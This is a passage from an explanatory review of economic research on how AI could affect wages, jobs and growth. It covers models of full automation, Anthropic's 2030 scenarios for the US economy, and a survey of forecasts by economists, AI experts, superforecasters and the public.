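The formula doesn't determine whether the final wage is high or low. At the chip prices used by Erdil and Besiroglu, computing equal to one brain costs about $5,000 a year under the low estimate and $5 million under the high one. Chip prices would change if AI could do every job, but the example shows how much the final wage depends on the efficiency of the software.

Wages keep rising in Restrepo's model if machines also do research, because better technology makes each unit of computing more valuable. If computing grows by 30% a year, and sustaining each extra 1% of technological progress takes 3% more research, wages grow by about 10% a year. Output grows by about 40% a year, so labour's share of income still shrinks towards zero.

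### Could wages end up lower than today?

Restrepo argues that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI. If a representative 1% of workers moved into a zone without AGI and worked exactly as before, they would produce what they used to. A competitive economy already puts resources to their best use, so the move could not raise total output. These workers' wages, which equal what they contribute to output outside the zone, must therefore be at least as much as they would produce inside it.

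The argument is valid under its assumptions, but its conclusion is weaker than it seems, because it compares AGI with an economy that has no computing and in which human skill is the only scarce input. Today's workers also use buildings, vehicles and computers, and a zone without AGI would have to rent these at prices set by the AGI economy. In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also consider it unclear whether workers would gain from a move from today's partial automation to full automation.

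This also explains how Restrepo's result can be consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. There, the wage after full automation equals the wage in an economy with no machines. Workers lose the wage gains that came from machines that required human labor.

Restrepo concedes that the argument fails for wages if land or another resource is scarce, because the zone would have to compete for it. Even then, the sum of wages and land rents would not fall. The argument also applies to workers as a group, not to each individual. A worker's pay can drop suddenly if better software automates their last remaining task overnight, but it adjusts gradually if automation is delayed by a shortage of computing.

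### When wages rise and when they fall

Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If newcomers have the same skills as existing workers, wages end up unchanged once investment has supplied everyone with equipment. If their skills differ, existing workers as a group gain from trading with them, although those in competing jobs may lose. Both results require constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling people, robots and equipment doubles output.

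That condition can fail when production needs natural resources, because nobody can double the supply of land. The table shows how average wages change as machines multiply and improve while people's productivity stays the same.

| How well machines replace people | Resources not scarce | Natural resources earn a fixed share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfectly, but with an elasticity above one | wages rise rapidly | wages rise if the elasticity is below 1 ÷ resource share |
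| Perfectly | wages stagnate | wages fall towards zero |

With a resource share of 5%, close to today's, wages would rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between people and machines stayed below 20. So even a small difference between people and machines could keep scarce land from pushing wages down.

Wages also depend on which technology improves. Suppose one part of the economy uses only robots, while another uses people and equipment. Better robots draw investment away from the equipment that makes people productive. If equipment earns a third of income in the human sector, wages fall unless the technology there improves more than half as fast as robots do. If robots improved by 10% a year, the technology people work with would have to improve by more than 5% a year, which is fast by historical standards.

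Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, estimates about a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He expects AI workers to multiply faster than railways and factories, leaving too little equipment for each worker. Later, land and energy would become the constraint. He thinks new technology could keep wages rising for many years, but not forever, since even 1% annual progress over 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129.

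His long-run argument is plausible, but it concerns a limit that may be thousands of years away, so it is little help in predicting the next 20. The short-run risk depends on how quickly AI can build infrastructure, which he doesn't estimate. The economist Seth Benzell was more hopeful when he discussed Restrepo's paper on Empiricrafting, giving a 71% chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today. His co-host, Andrey Fradkin, remained agnostic.

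### Comparative advantage

A common reply is that people will always have work because of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better at everything, it cannot do everything at once, so it makes sense to leave some tasks to people. The essay *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that AGI would face constraints similar to those of a highly skilled person, who cannot work on an assembly line and teach at a university at the same time.

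The principle of comparative advantage is correct, but it doesn't guarantee a decent wage. Suppose one computer can write 100 reports a day or keep the books for 10 firms, while a person can write one report or keep the books for one firm. The person has a comparative advantage in bookkeeping, because a person can do a tenth of the computer's work there and only a hundredth in report writing. But if the computer costs $10 a day to rent, the person can earn at most $1 a day.

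Comparative advantage supports high wages only while computing is scarce and has very valuable uses. Restrepo adds that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that particular kinds of bottleneck work will be left to people. If only people produced energy, for example, its supply would stay fixed while everything else expanded, so machines would have to produce energy too.

Another reply, from Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, is that historically, new human tasks seem to have appeared faster than machines replaced old ones. This is good evidence about machines with limited abilities, but Trammell and Korinek answer that people have a finite set of abilities, and machines with all of them could do the new tasks too.

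### Jobs that the law reserves for people

A government could keep labour scarce by banning machines from some jobs. Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers. Under their wage equation, if machines did 95% of tasks and the law reserved the other 5% for people, wages would reach about 33 times their starting level after decades of investment. Labour would still receive about half of all income.

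The effect is so large because the model treats every task as essential. If the reserved work were supplementary, as Restrepo thinks judging may be, people could buy less of it when it became expensive, and wages would rise much less. The model also assumes that any worker can do the reserved tasks, but a country needs few judges.

Keeping such laws would mean giving up output. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation to maximise wage growth. It starts to do so after 14 years, and the country eventually forgoes almost all the output it could have had. They also note that it would be hard to justify keeping human judges if AI systems proved fairer. In *Transformative AI*, a talk at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) accordingly listed laws among the temporary barriers to automation, along with slow adoption and mistrust of machines.

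### Customers who want a person

Korinek expects demand for human workers to last longer in overseeing AI and in work where the person is part of the product, as in sport, the arts, religion and close personal relationships. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, calls the wider category the "relational sector" and predicts that workers will move into it as they once moved from farms to factories and offices. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he adds that people are naturally scarce, which would support the price of what only they can provide.

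If output grew enough, workers could earn as much in total as they do today even if people spent only a small share of their income on human labour. That share would need to be 6% if output rose tenfold, or 20% if it tripled.

Restrepo doubts that people strongly prefer human providers in medicine or therapy, since few parents would keep a sick child from a much better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. His argument is weaker for sport, where, as Thompson and colleagues point out, human struggle is part of what people pay to see. They also cite evidence that people spend a larger share of their income on healthcare, entertainment and education as they get richer. But people have so far had to buy these services from other people, so the data cannot show whether they want the human contact or just the service.

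Demand for human work could last without providing a living for everyone. Trammell and Korinek note that total spending on horses has not approached zero since cars arrived, but *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that there are far fewer horses. The earnings from this work may also go mostly to a few performers.

### If wages are too low to live on

In an economy that depends on human workers, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because the workforce would shrink and employers would have to pay more. Barnett argues that AI workers remove this floor. If an AI worker needs less energy than a person, the market wage can settle at the cost of running the AI. A person's wage could then be too low to cover food even in a very rich economy, especially if data centres and farms competed for land.

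People could still live well on income from capital or public payments. In the example where output triples, workers would be no worse off overall if they owned 7% of the capital. But ownership is very unequal. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares, where zero means perfect equality and one means one person has everything. The paper concludes that the policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently are giving everyone a stake in capital and paying a basic income out of taxes on capital.

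## The Anthropic scenarios for the US economy in 2030

In a September 2026 paper for the Anthropic Institute, Korinek and colleagues model the US economy from mid-2026 to the start of 2030. AI will do only some of the work in those years, so models of full automation are little help. The institute is part of Anthropic, which develops and sells the Claude AI models, and Korinek now works at the company. One of his four co-authors is Charles Jones, whose earlier work pointed to very different growth rates from Korinek's. The paper presents a modest, a substantial and an extreme scenario and assigns them no probabilities.

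### From tasks to jobs

The model divides the economy's work into tasks, and each task into the separate occasions when someone does it. In the task of reviewing contracts, for example, AI may do some of the reviews while lawyers do the others. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page where readers can enter their own assumptions, uses a nurse's day to show the different ways AI can affect tasks. The nurse still bathes patients. AI helps her draft discharge instructions, and it may chart vital signs by itself. Checking how well an AI system prioritises incoming patients is a new task.

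Korinek and colleagues describe AI with five numbers: the share of the economy's work that AI can affect, the share of that work for which people use it, the productivity gain from each use, the share of uses in which AI replaces the worker instead of assisting, and the number of new human tasks for each automated one. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of all work and that people used it for 10% of that, or 1.4% of the total. The 14% comes from records of how people use Claude in their jobs. The 10% is a judgement based on Census Bureau surveys, in which 18% of firms used AI in late 2025. All three scenarios start from these two figures and diverge almost entirely after 2027.

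In the model, AI directly affects only knowledge workers (people in management, professional, sales and office jobs), who make up 62% of US employment. As AI takes over their tasks, firms need fewer of them. The economy also gets richer, which raises demand for electricians, cooks and drivers, so some knowledge workers have to change occupation.

Changing occupation leads to unemployment for two reasons. First, pay in knowledge work falls only gradually towards the level at which firms would keep everyone, and firms lay people off in the meantime. Half the remaining gap closes each year. Second, job seekers are at a disadvantage outside their old field. In normal times, only 19% of unemployed knowledge workers who find a job take one in another kind of work, and Korinek and colleagues assume that switching gets harder when many people try it at once. In the substantial scenario, AI displaces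 2.5% of all US workers from knowledge work by 2030. By then, according to Anthropic's figures, 1.8% have moved to other occupations and 0.7% still need to.

The table gives the paper's main inputs and results. Results are for the start of 2030, and brackets show the value without AI or in normal times.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | | |
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
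| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per use, in logarithms | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of uses in which AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of job search outside the old field (0.17) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Share of missing jobs that growing occupations advertise each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |
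| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Extra capital, in %, for each 1% rise in its rental price | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Share of the knowledge-pay gap left after a year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Output and capital** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the last year (2.0%) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Total factor productivity (TFP), compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
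| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Net return on capital (6.5%) | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| **Incomes, compared with no AI** | | | |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Knowledge workers' wage | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wage | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total income of workers | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total income from capital | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
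| Labour's share of income (60%) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| **Jobs** | | | |
| Knowledge employment, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among knowledge workers (2.9%) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers (3.8%) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The figures that newspapers repeated most often, for GDP, growth, unemployment and labour's share, all match the paper. However, Korinek and colleagues measure growth in logarithms, and their 15.4% growth rate for the extreme scenario is 16.6% in the usual measure. That rate applies only to the final year. GDP in that scenario rises by 40% from mid-2026 to the start of 2030, an average of about 10% a year. Anthropic describes growth in the substantial scenario as about twice the normal rate, which is right for the whole period, but by the final year growth is nearly three times the normal rate.

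The National's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026) opens by claiming that more than one in five white-collar workers could be unemployed within four years. The paper's figure is 17.9%, which the article reports later. The mistake may come from the 21.5% fall in knowledge employment, which includes people who have moved to other occupations.

In the extreme scenario, the paper gives a 0.5% gain in workers' total income. Calculating it from the rounded figures for output and labour's share gives a loss of about 1% because of the rounding.

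### Why GDP rises more than productivity

For small changes, the model gives the same productivity gain as the task-counting formula that Acemoglu uses. Multiplying the share of work AI can affect, its adoption, the gain per use and labour's 60% share of income gives:

- modest: 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.7%
- substantial: 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.60 = 3.2%
- extreme: 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 14.4%

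The full model gives 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4%. The shortcut's estimate is too high in the extreme case because the tasks that AI makes cheap become a smaller share of spending.

GDP rises more than twice as much as TFP because the economy also adds capital. When AI automates a task, a firm pays for computing instead of wages, so the country needs more data centres and equipment. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock ends up 13.8% larger than it would have been. Capital earns about 42% of income on average over the period, so this adds roughly 5.6% to output. Higher unemployment lowers output by about half a point. These two effects and the 3.1% from TFP account for the 8.3% rise in GDP.

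The extra capital has to come from investors, and nobody knows how much they would supply. Korinek and colleagues assume that investors supply 3% more capital when its rental price rises by 1%. If investors supplied only 1% more, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21% higher than without AI instead of 32%, and the average wage would be 9% lower instead of 10% higher. If investors supplied any amount of capital at today's return, the average wage would be 30% higher. Whether wages rise or fall therefore depends on how investors respond to higher returns, which has little to do with AI's abilities.

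The productivity gain depends on adoption, the gain per use and the share of work affected. Adoption differs most between scenarios. It is three times as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, while the gain per use is 2.7 times as high and the share of affected work 2.5 times. The next table starts from the modest scenario and changes one assumption at a time to its value in the extreme scenario, using the paper's equations for an economy in which displaced workers find new jobs immediately.

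| Changed to its extreme value | GDP, compared with no AI | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1.6% | 59.4% |
| Adoption | +4.9% | 58.2% |
| Share of work that AI can affect | +4.1% | 58.5% |
| Share of uses that replace workers, and number of new tasks | +3.5% | 57.7% |
| Productivity gain per use | +2.7% | 59.6% |

No single change produces a GDP gain close to 32%, so the extreme scenario requires AI to be very capable, widely used and mostly a replacement for workers, all by 2030. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who leads the institute, expects AI to improve very fast but to spread more slowly than people think, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026). If adoption stayed at the modest 20% while every other input took its extreme value, the same equations would give a GDP gain of about 12%, much closer to the substantial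 scenario than to the extreme one.

### Compensating knowledge workers

In the extreme scenario, owners of capital receive nearly all of the extra output, and knowledge workers lose about as much as other workers gain. Knowledge workers would have earned about 37% of GDP without AI. Their total pay is 31% lower than it would have been, a loss equal to 11.6% of no-AI GDP, or about 9% of the scenario's larger GDP. Restoring their income to its no-AI level would take a transfer of about $3.9 trillion a year, which Korinek and colleagues compare to Social Security and Medicare combined.

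They say the rest of the economy would still be more than 20% ahead after paying for the transfer. Their results imply about 50%, because the 32% rise in GDP already allows for what knowledge workers lose. The economy could clearly fund the transfer, but they note that no country has made transfers on this scale in response to a new technology. After Chinese imports displaced American factory workers, for example, most of those who lost out were never fully compensated. Clark is more hopeful and argues that such fast growth would give governments options unimaginable today.

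Workers' losses could be harder to compensate for if AI is less capable, because automation that saves firms only a little money can still eliminate whole jobs while leaving much less extra income to share. In one variant, AI's abilities, adoption and productivity gains match the substantial scenario, but it replaces workers as often as in the extreme one, and investors supply little extra capital. GDP rises by 7.2%, while workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of no-AI GDP. Restoring knowledge workers' income to its no-AI level would take 84% of the GDP gain.

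### Amodei's unemployment warning

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the best-known prediction of mass unemployment from AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in May 2025 that he thought AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He also described a possible future in which the economy grows by 10% a year and 20% of people have no job.

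Unemployment reaches that range only in the extreme scenario, where it is 11.9%, near the bottom of the range. It stays below 5% in the other two. The model cannot be used to test his claim about entry-level jobs because it does not distinguish beginners from experienced workers.

The 11.9% also depends on how quickly pay adjusts. When knowledge workers' pay falls quickly, firms keep more of them. Korinek and colleagues find no agreed estimate of this speed and vary it for the extreme scenario.

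| How fast the pay of knowledge workers adjusts | Their wage, compared with no AI | Their unemployment | Overall unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | −42.2% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| Half the gap closes each year (main case) | −11.5% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| A quarter of the gap closes each year | −2.9% | 21.7% | 13.9% |
| A tenth of the gap closes each year | +2.8% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

Unemployment could therefore stay low even in the extreme scenario, but only if knowledge workers accepted a very large pay cut. If pay adjusts very slowly, unemployment rises to 15%, still well short of Amodei's 20%. The model leaves out recessions, which could push unemployment higher.

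Amodei's own account has varied. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Amodei stressed how automating 90% of a job could make people far more productive at the remaining 10%. A month later he argued that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. Fortune (2026) suggests that his tone was softer in May either because new evidence may have changed his mind or because his earlier warnings may have become politically damaging.

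Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and a co-author of the paper, wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. His forecast is compatible with the extreme scenario, in which most of the disruption comes after 2027, but it means Amodei's warning would have to come true in the second half of his five-year window.

### What Americans expect

The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for the paper in August 2026. It asked them when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, how widely people would use it, how much time it saves, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. It did not ask them to forecast GDP or unemployment. Korinek and colleagues converted each person's answers into inputs for the model and ran it for that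 person.

The typical respondent expected AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, and people to use it for 40% of what it could do. The respondent also expected about half of that use to replace workers, and displaced workers to need about eight months to find a new job, compared with three in normal times. Opinions on the hardest tasks varied widely. For example, 39% expected AI to make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, while 40% thought it never would.

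The median result is close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment at 4.6%. The middle half of the GDP results runs from 3% to 19%. Anthropic's web page gives 10% for GDP and around 5% for unemployment, probably because it runs the median answers through the model, while the paper takes the median of the individual results. The web page also reports that about 10% of respondents have views in line with the extreme scenario.

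The Morning Consult survey is weak evidence that the public expects the substantial scenario. Some people were asked about 2027 instead of 2030, and others skipped questions or were unsure, so the results come from only 3,259 people. Inputs that the survey didn't cover, such as the number of new tasks, came from the substantial scenario, which pulls the results towards it. The survey also asked about time savings from today's AI, but the model uses the answers as forecasts for 2030.

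The answers about AI's ability also depend heavily on how the question is asked. Morning Consult asked knowledge workers what share of their own working hours would go to tasks that AI could do about as well as they can by 2030. The median answer was 27%, while the same group's answers about the eight tasks implied 71%. These workers seem to expect much more from AI in general than in their own jobs. With 27% as the input and the other median answers unchanged, the GDP gain would be only about 4%.

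### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is robots. In the extreme scenario, workers outside knowledge work earn 34% more because AI cannot do their jobs and too few knowledge workers manage to switch to them. If robots also improved quickly, that pay rise would be smaller, and displaced knowledge workers would have fewer jobs to move into.

Korinek and colleagues also leave out recessions and financial crises. When people lose their jobs they spend less, which can lead to layoffs at firms that don't use AI. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that the model calculates GDP from what the economy can produce and doesn't account for whether anyone can afford to buy it. Including these effects would make the extreme scenario worse for workers, perhaps much worse.

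Displaced workers in the model also earn the full wage of their new occupation from the first day, although studies of real layoffs find lasting losses in pay. The unemployment figures may be too high, though, because everyone in the model without a job keeps looking for one.

The model also omits government policy, whether it helps displaced workers or slows AI down. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) mentions opposition to data centres and demands for a pause in AI development. The model excludes catastrophes caused by AI too, an omission that Gizmodo mocked.

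Research plays only a small part in the scenarios. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by just 0.6% by 2030, because research still needs physical work and its benefits build up over decades. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound. The model also leaves out any effect of better research on AI itself, yet Anthropic says that the extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves. Self-improvement is therefore part of the assumptions about how capable and productive AI becomes, and the model cannot be used to predict whether it will happen.

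### Criticism from other economists

In an essay that Nolan describes, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject predictions of double-digit growth within the next decade. They point out that becoming ten times richer in 15 years requires growth of 16.6% a year, which would make the world 100 times richer in 30 years. The extreme scenario ends at the same 16.6% rate. According to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Amodei has suggested that AI could raise growth to 10% to 15% a year.

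Moll thinks explosive growth would require five things. Automation would have to spread faster than ever before, people would have to keep spending on whatever AI made cheap, and demand would have to keep up with all the new output. AI would also have to automate AI research, and there would have to be no major cyber incident that destroyed trust and investment. He suspects that people in the AI industry extrapolate from their own sector.

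His condition about the speed of automation is the easiest to check against the scenarios. AI's share of all work would have to rise from 1.4% in mid-2026 to 30% at the start of 2030, doubling about every nine and a half months. It would double about every 13 or 14 months in the substantial scenario and about every 28 in the modest one. Axios quotes Korinek as saying that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's abilities and use are growing. That seems right for AI's share of work, but it will take longer to distinguish the scenarios by GDP and unemployment.

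Moll was also one of 18 economists Anthropic thanks for commenting on an early draft. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data. More than one argued that AI could speed up technological progress more than the model allows. In Epoch AI's model, growth can pass 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, roughly the level of automation in the extreme scenario.

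Some reviewers also questioned whether the jobs that AI affects will shrink at all. They shrink in the model largely because of its assumed elasticity of 0.5. At that value, demand for a task rises by only half the percentage by which its cost falls, so workers whom AI assists have less to do. If cheaper software or legal advice led people to buy far more of it, employment in those fields could grow. The elasticity probably differs between kinds of knowledge work, so a single value is a poor guide to which jobs will disappear.

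Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see AI's future. CNN (2025) called Amodei a salesman who benefits from making the product look inevitable and frighteningly powerful. Readers can easily check the paper's arithmetic from its published equations, and several of its assumptions, such as the small effect on research, make AI look less powerful. The inputs for 2030 deserve more suspicion, because Korinek and colleagues chose them and no data can yet confirm them. The estimate of current exposure also relies on data about Claude that only Anthropic can collect.

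## What economists, AI experts and markets expect

Unlike the Anthropic paper, the survey by Karger and colleagues attaches a probability to each of its scenarios. Economists and others also forecast growth and jobs at each speed of AI progress. The interest rates investors accept reflect their expectations, and a few people have bet money on future growth.

### Four groups and three scenarios

Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public completed the survey. The AI experts were 27 employees of AI companies and 25 policy researchers. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly from forecasting tournaments. Answering the questions took eight hours on average, and economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour.

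Respondents first judged which of three descriptions would best match AI at the end of 2030. An ability counted only if an AI system could do the work about as reliably as a professional, for no more than the professional's pay.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated laboratories with human assistants quickly improve solar cells or fusion components | Automated researchers do years of work in days, weeks or months |
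| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Almost all freelance jobs that take up to five days | No human freelancer can do better |
| Writing | Respectable short stories, but novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that a publisher would release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Business | Resolves most customer complaints | Runs projects lasting several days | Manages a company like a highly competent chief executive |
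| Robots | Unload a dishwasher in some homes, more slowly than most people | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home, faster than most people |
| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |

The groups' forecasts were fairly close. AI experts gave a 62% chance of moderate or rapid progress combined, and economists gave 61%. Superforecasters gave a 13% chance of rapid progress alone, and the public gave 18%.

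These probabilities may already be too low. A different expert panel answered the same question in February and early March 2026, and its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey. Some of the difference may come from who was on the panel rather than from newer evidence. But by September even Moll and Imas, who doubt that AI will soon bring double-digit growth, wrote that an explosion in AI's capabilities was already happening.

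### Growth and jobs under rapid progress

The next table gives each group's median forecasts. Where available, brackets show the medians of respondents' 10th and 90th percentile forecasts. A typical respondent thought there was an 80% chance that the result would fall within this range.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GDP growth a year, 2025 to 2029** | | | | |
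| All things considered | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 2.5% (1.2–4.4) | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 2.4% (1.0–3.9) |
| If progress is rapid | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) | 3.7% (2.2–6.5) | 3.7% (2.0–6.0) | 3.5% |
| **GDP growth a year, 2045 to 2049** | | | | |
| All things considered | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| If progress is rapid | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) |
| **Labour force participation, start of 2050** | | | | |
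| All things considered | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| If progress is rapid | 55.0% (45.5–61.0) | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

No group's median comes close to 30% growth, even with AI that can outperform people at most tasks. The economists' figure for rapid progress is also below the 4% to 5% that Moll and Imas call a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

The periods in the question make the growth forecasts hard to interpret. The first runs from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, but the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, so the 3.3% mostly concerns the years before such AI exists. The second period starts in 2045. If rapid progress caused a boom in the 2030s that then faded, neither forecast would capture it. Karger and colleagues calculate that rapid progress would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than the economists' ordinary forecast implies, but this assumes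 the growth rate changes in a straight line between the two periods.

The participation forecasts avoid this problem, because they refer to a single date and would reflect whatever had happened by then. The economists' forecast for 2050, which does not assume rapid progress, is a rate of 58.3%. That is almost four points below the Congressional Budget Office's projection of about 62%, which already allows for an ageing population. The difference is about 10 million people.

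In the rapid scenario, Karger and colleagues attribute another 10 million or so lost jobs to AI, by a separate calculation. Economists expect participation of 55% with rapid progress and 59.2% with slow progress. Applied to the 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, that 4.2-point gap is about 11 million people, which they round down. (These 10 million and the previous 10 million overlap, so one should not add them together.)

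In their written answers, economists most often explained their low growth forecasts for highly capable AI by citing the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Under rapid progress, the economists expected generative AI to assist only 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles.

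Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest growth by 2030, but a weaker reason to expect growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s, some 15 years after robots become able to do the hardest factory work for no more than a worker's pay. Trammell and Korinek found that growth models with such robots usually produce much higher figures. Some economists may have doubted that such robots would exist, even when asked to assume it. Karger and colleagues report that respondents who departed from the scenarios usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

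Economists also expect rapid progress to increase inequality. Their median forecast is that the richest 10% of households would own 80% of US wealth in 2050, up from 71% in 2023. But they also expect the median household's real income to be higher, at $100,000 compared with $93,000 in their ordinary forecast.

### Do experts disagree about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham compared published growth forecasts and concluded, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics" (quoted in Karger and colleagues). On this view, people who expect 30% growth and people who expect 2% would mostly agree if they agreed on how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues measured how much each kind of disagreement adds to the spread of forecasts and concluded the opposite, that forecasters disagree more about the economics than about the AI.

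Their paper illustrates the method with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Both are unsure of their growth figures, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points under rapid progress and 0.6 otherwise.

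Giving both forecasters the same growth figure for each scenario isolates their disagreement about AI. The figures are 7.6% and 2.24%, the averages of their forecasts weighted by the probability each forecaster gives the scenario. With these figures, A's probabilities imply growth of 4.4% and B's imply 2.8%. Each is 0.8 points from their average, so the variance is about 0.65. Comparing their own forecasts within each scenario, 8% with 6% and 2% with 2.4%, isolates their disagreement about the economy. Weighted by the scenarios' probabilities, these differences have a variance of 0.19. The total variance is 6.05, so disagreement about AI accounts for 11% of it and disagreement about the economy for 3%. The rest is each forecaster's own uncertainty.

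For the real economists, the result is reversed.

| Share of total variance | Example | GDP growth to 2030 | GDP growth, 2045 to 2049 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about AI progress | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Disagreement about the economy, given AI progress | 3% | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| Forecasters' own uncertainty about AI progress | 78% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Forecasters' own uncertainty about the economy, given AI progress | 8% | 79% | 75% | 57% |

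Economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them gave it less than a 7% chance, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But they expect it to add only about one percentage point to growth, so raising its probability from 7% to 20% hardly changes a growth forecast. In the example, rapid progress adds more than five points, so the same increase in probability changes the forecast much more.

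The method exaggerates the contrast. Because Karger and colleagues asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and overall, they had to combine slow and moderate progress into one category. An economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress may therefore appear to disagree about the economy when they differ only about AI progress. The effect is probably small, since the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart. By a rough calculation, it accounts for about 2 of the 16 percentage points in the 2030 growth column.

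The doubts about robots may matter more. If two economists imagine different robots when they read the same scenario, the calculation treats their disagreement as one about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it had a limited effect, because respondents who didn't follow the descriptions departed from them in broadly the same way. Still, some may have doubted the robots much more than others did.

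Both conclusions can be right, because they concern different sets of forecasts. The published projections assume very different AI. Acemoglu's estimate describes something close to the chatbots of 2023, while Korinek and Suh's 18% growth requires machines that can do everything. Cunningham's reading explains most of that gap. Karger and colleagues gave everyone they surveyed the same descriptions of AI and still found large differences in their forecasts, so agreeing about AI's abilities would not settle the argument among those people.

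Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests a third possibility, that the two sides start from different beliefs. This fits how often economists refer to earlier technologies. Someone who starts from 150 years of steady growth needs much stronger evidence to predict a break in that trend than someone who starts from the recent progress of AI.

### Weaknesses of the survey

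Only 3% of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. Just two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists the researchers had tried to recruit. Giving more weight to respondents from under-represented regions and experience levels changed the results little, but it cannot correct for a greater interest in AI among those willing to spend eight hours on the questions.

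The survey website may also have influenced the answers. It displayed past growth next to the questions, which Karger and colleagues think may have kept forecasts close to the historical record. The question about AI progress included the average answer from an earlier expert panel, 22% for rapid progress, which may have made respondents' answers more similar.

That question asked for the probability that a panel of experts in 2030 would most often choose each scenario, rather than asking directly what AI would be able to do. The blog post *Groupthink* objects that this was too difficult for the general public, and the data partly support the objection. Karger and colleagues had to drop about 40% of the public's growth forecasts from the variance calculation because the answers contradicted one another, compared with 7% to 16% of the economists'. The public's medians therefore deserve less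 weight than the experts'. They also differ from the results of Anthropic's survey, in which the public's answers about AI's abilities implied an 8.6% GDP gain by 2030.

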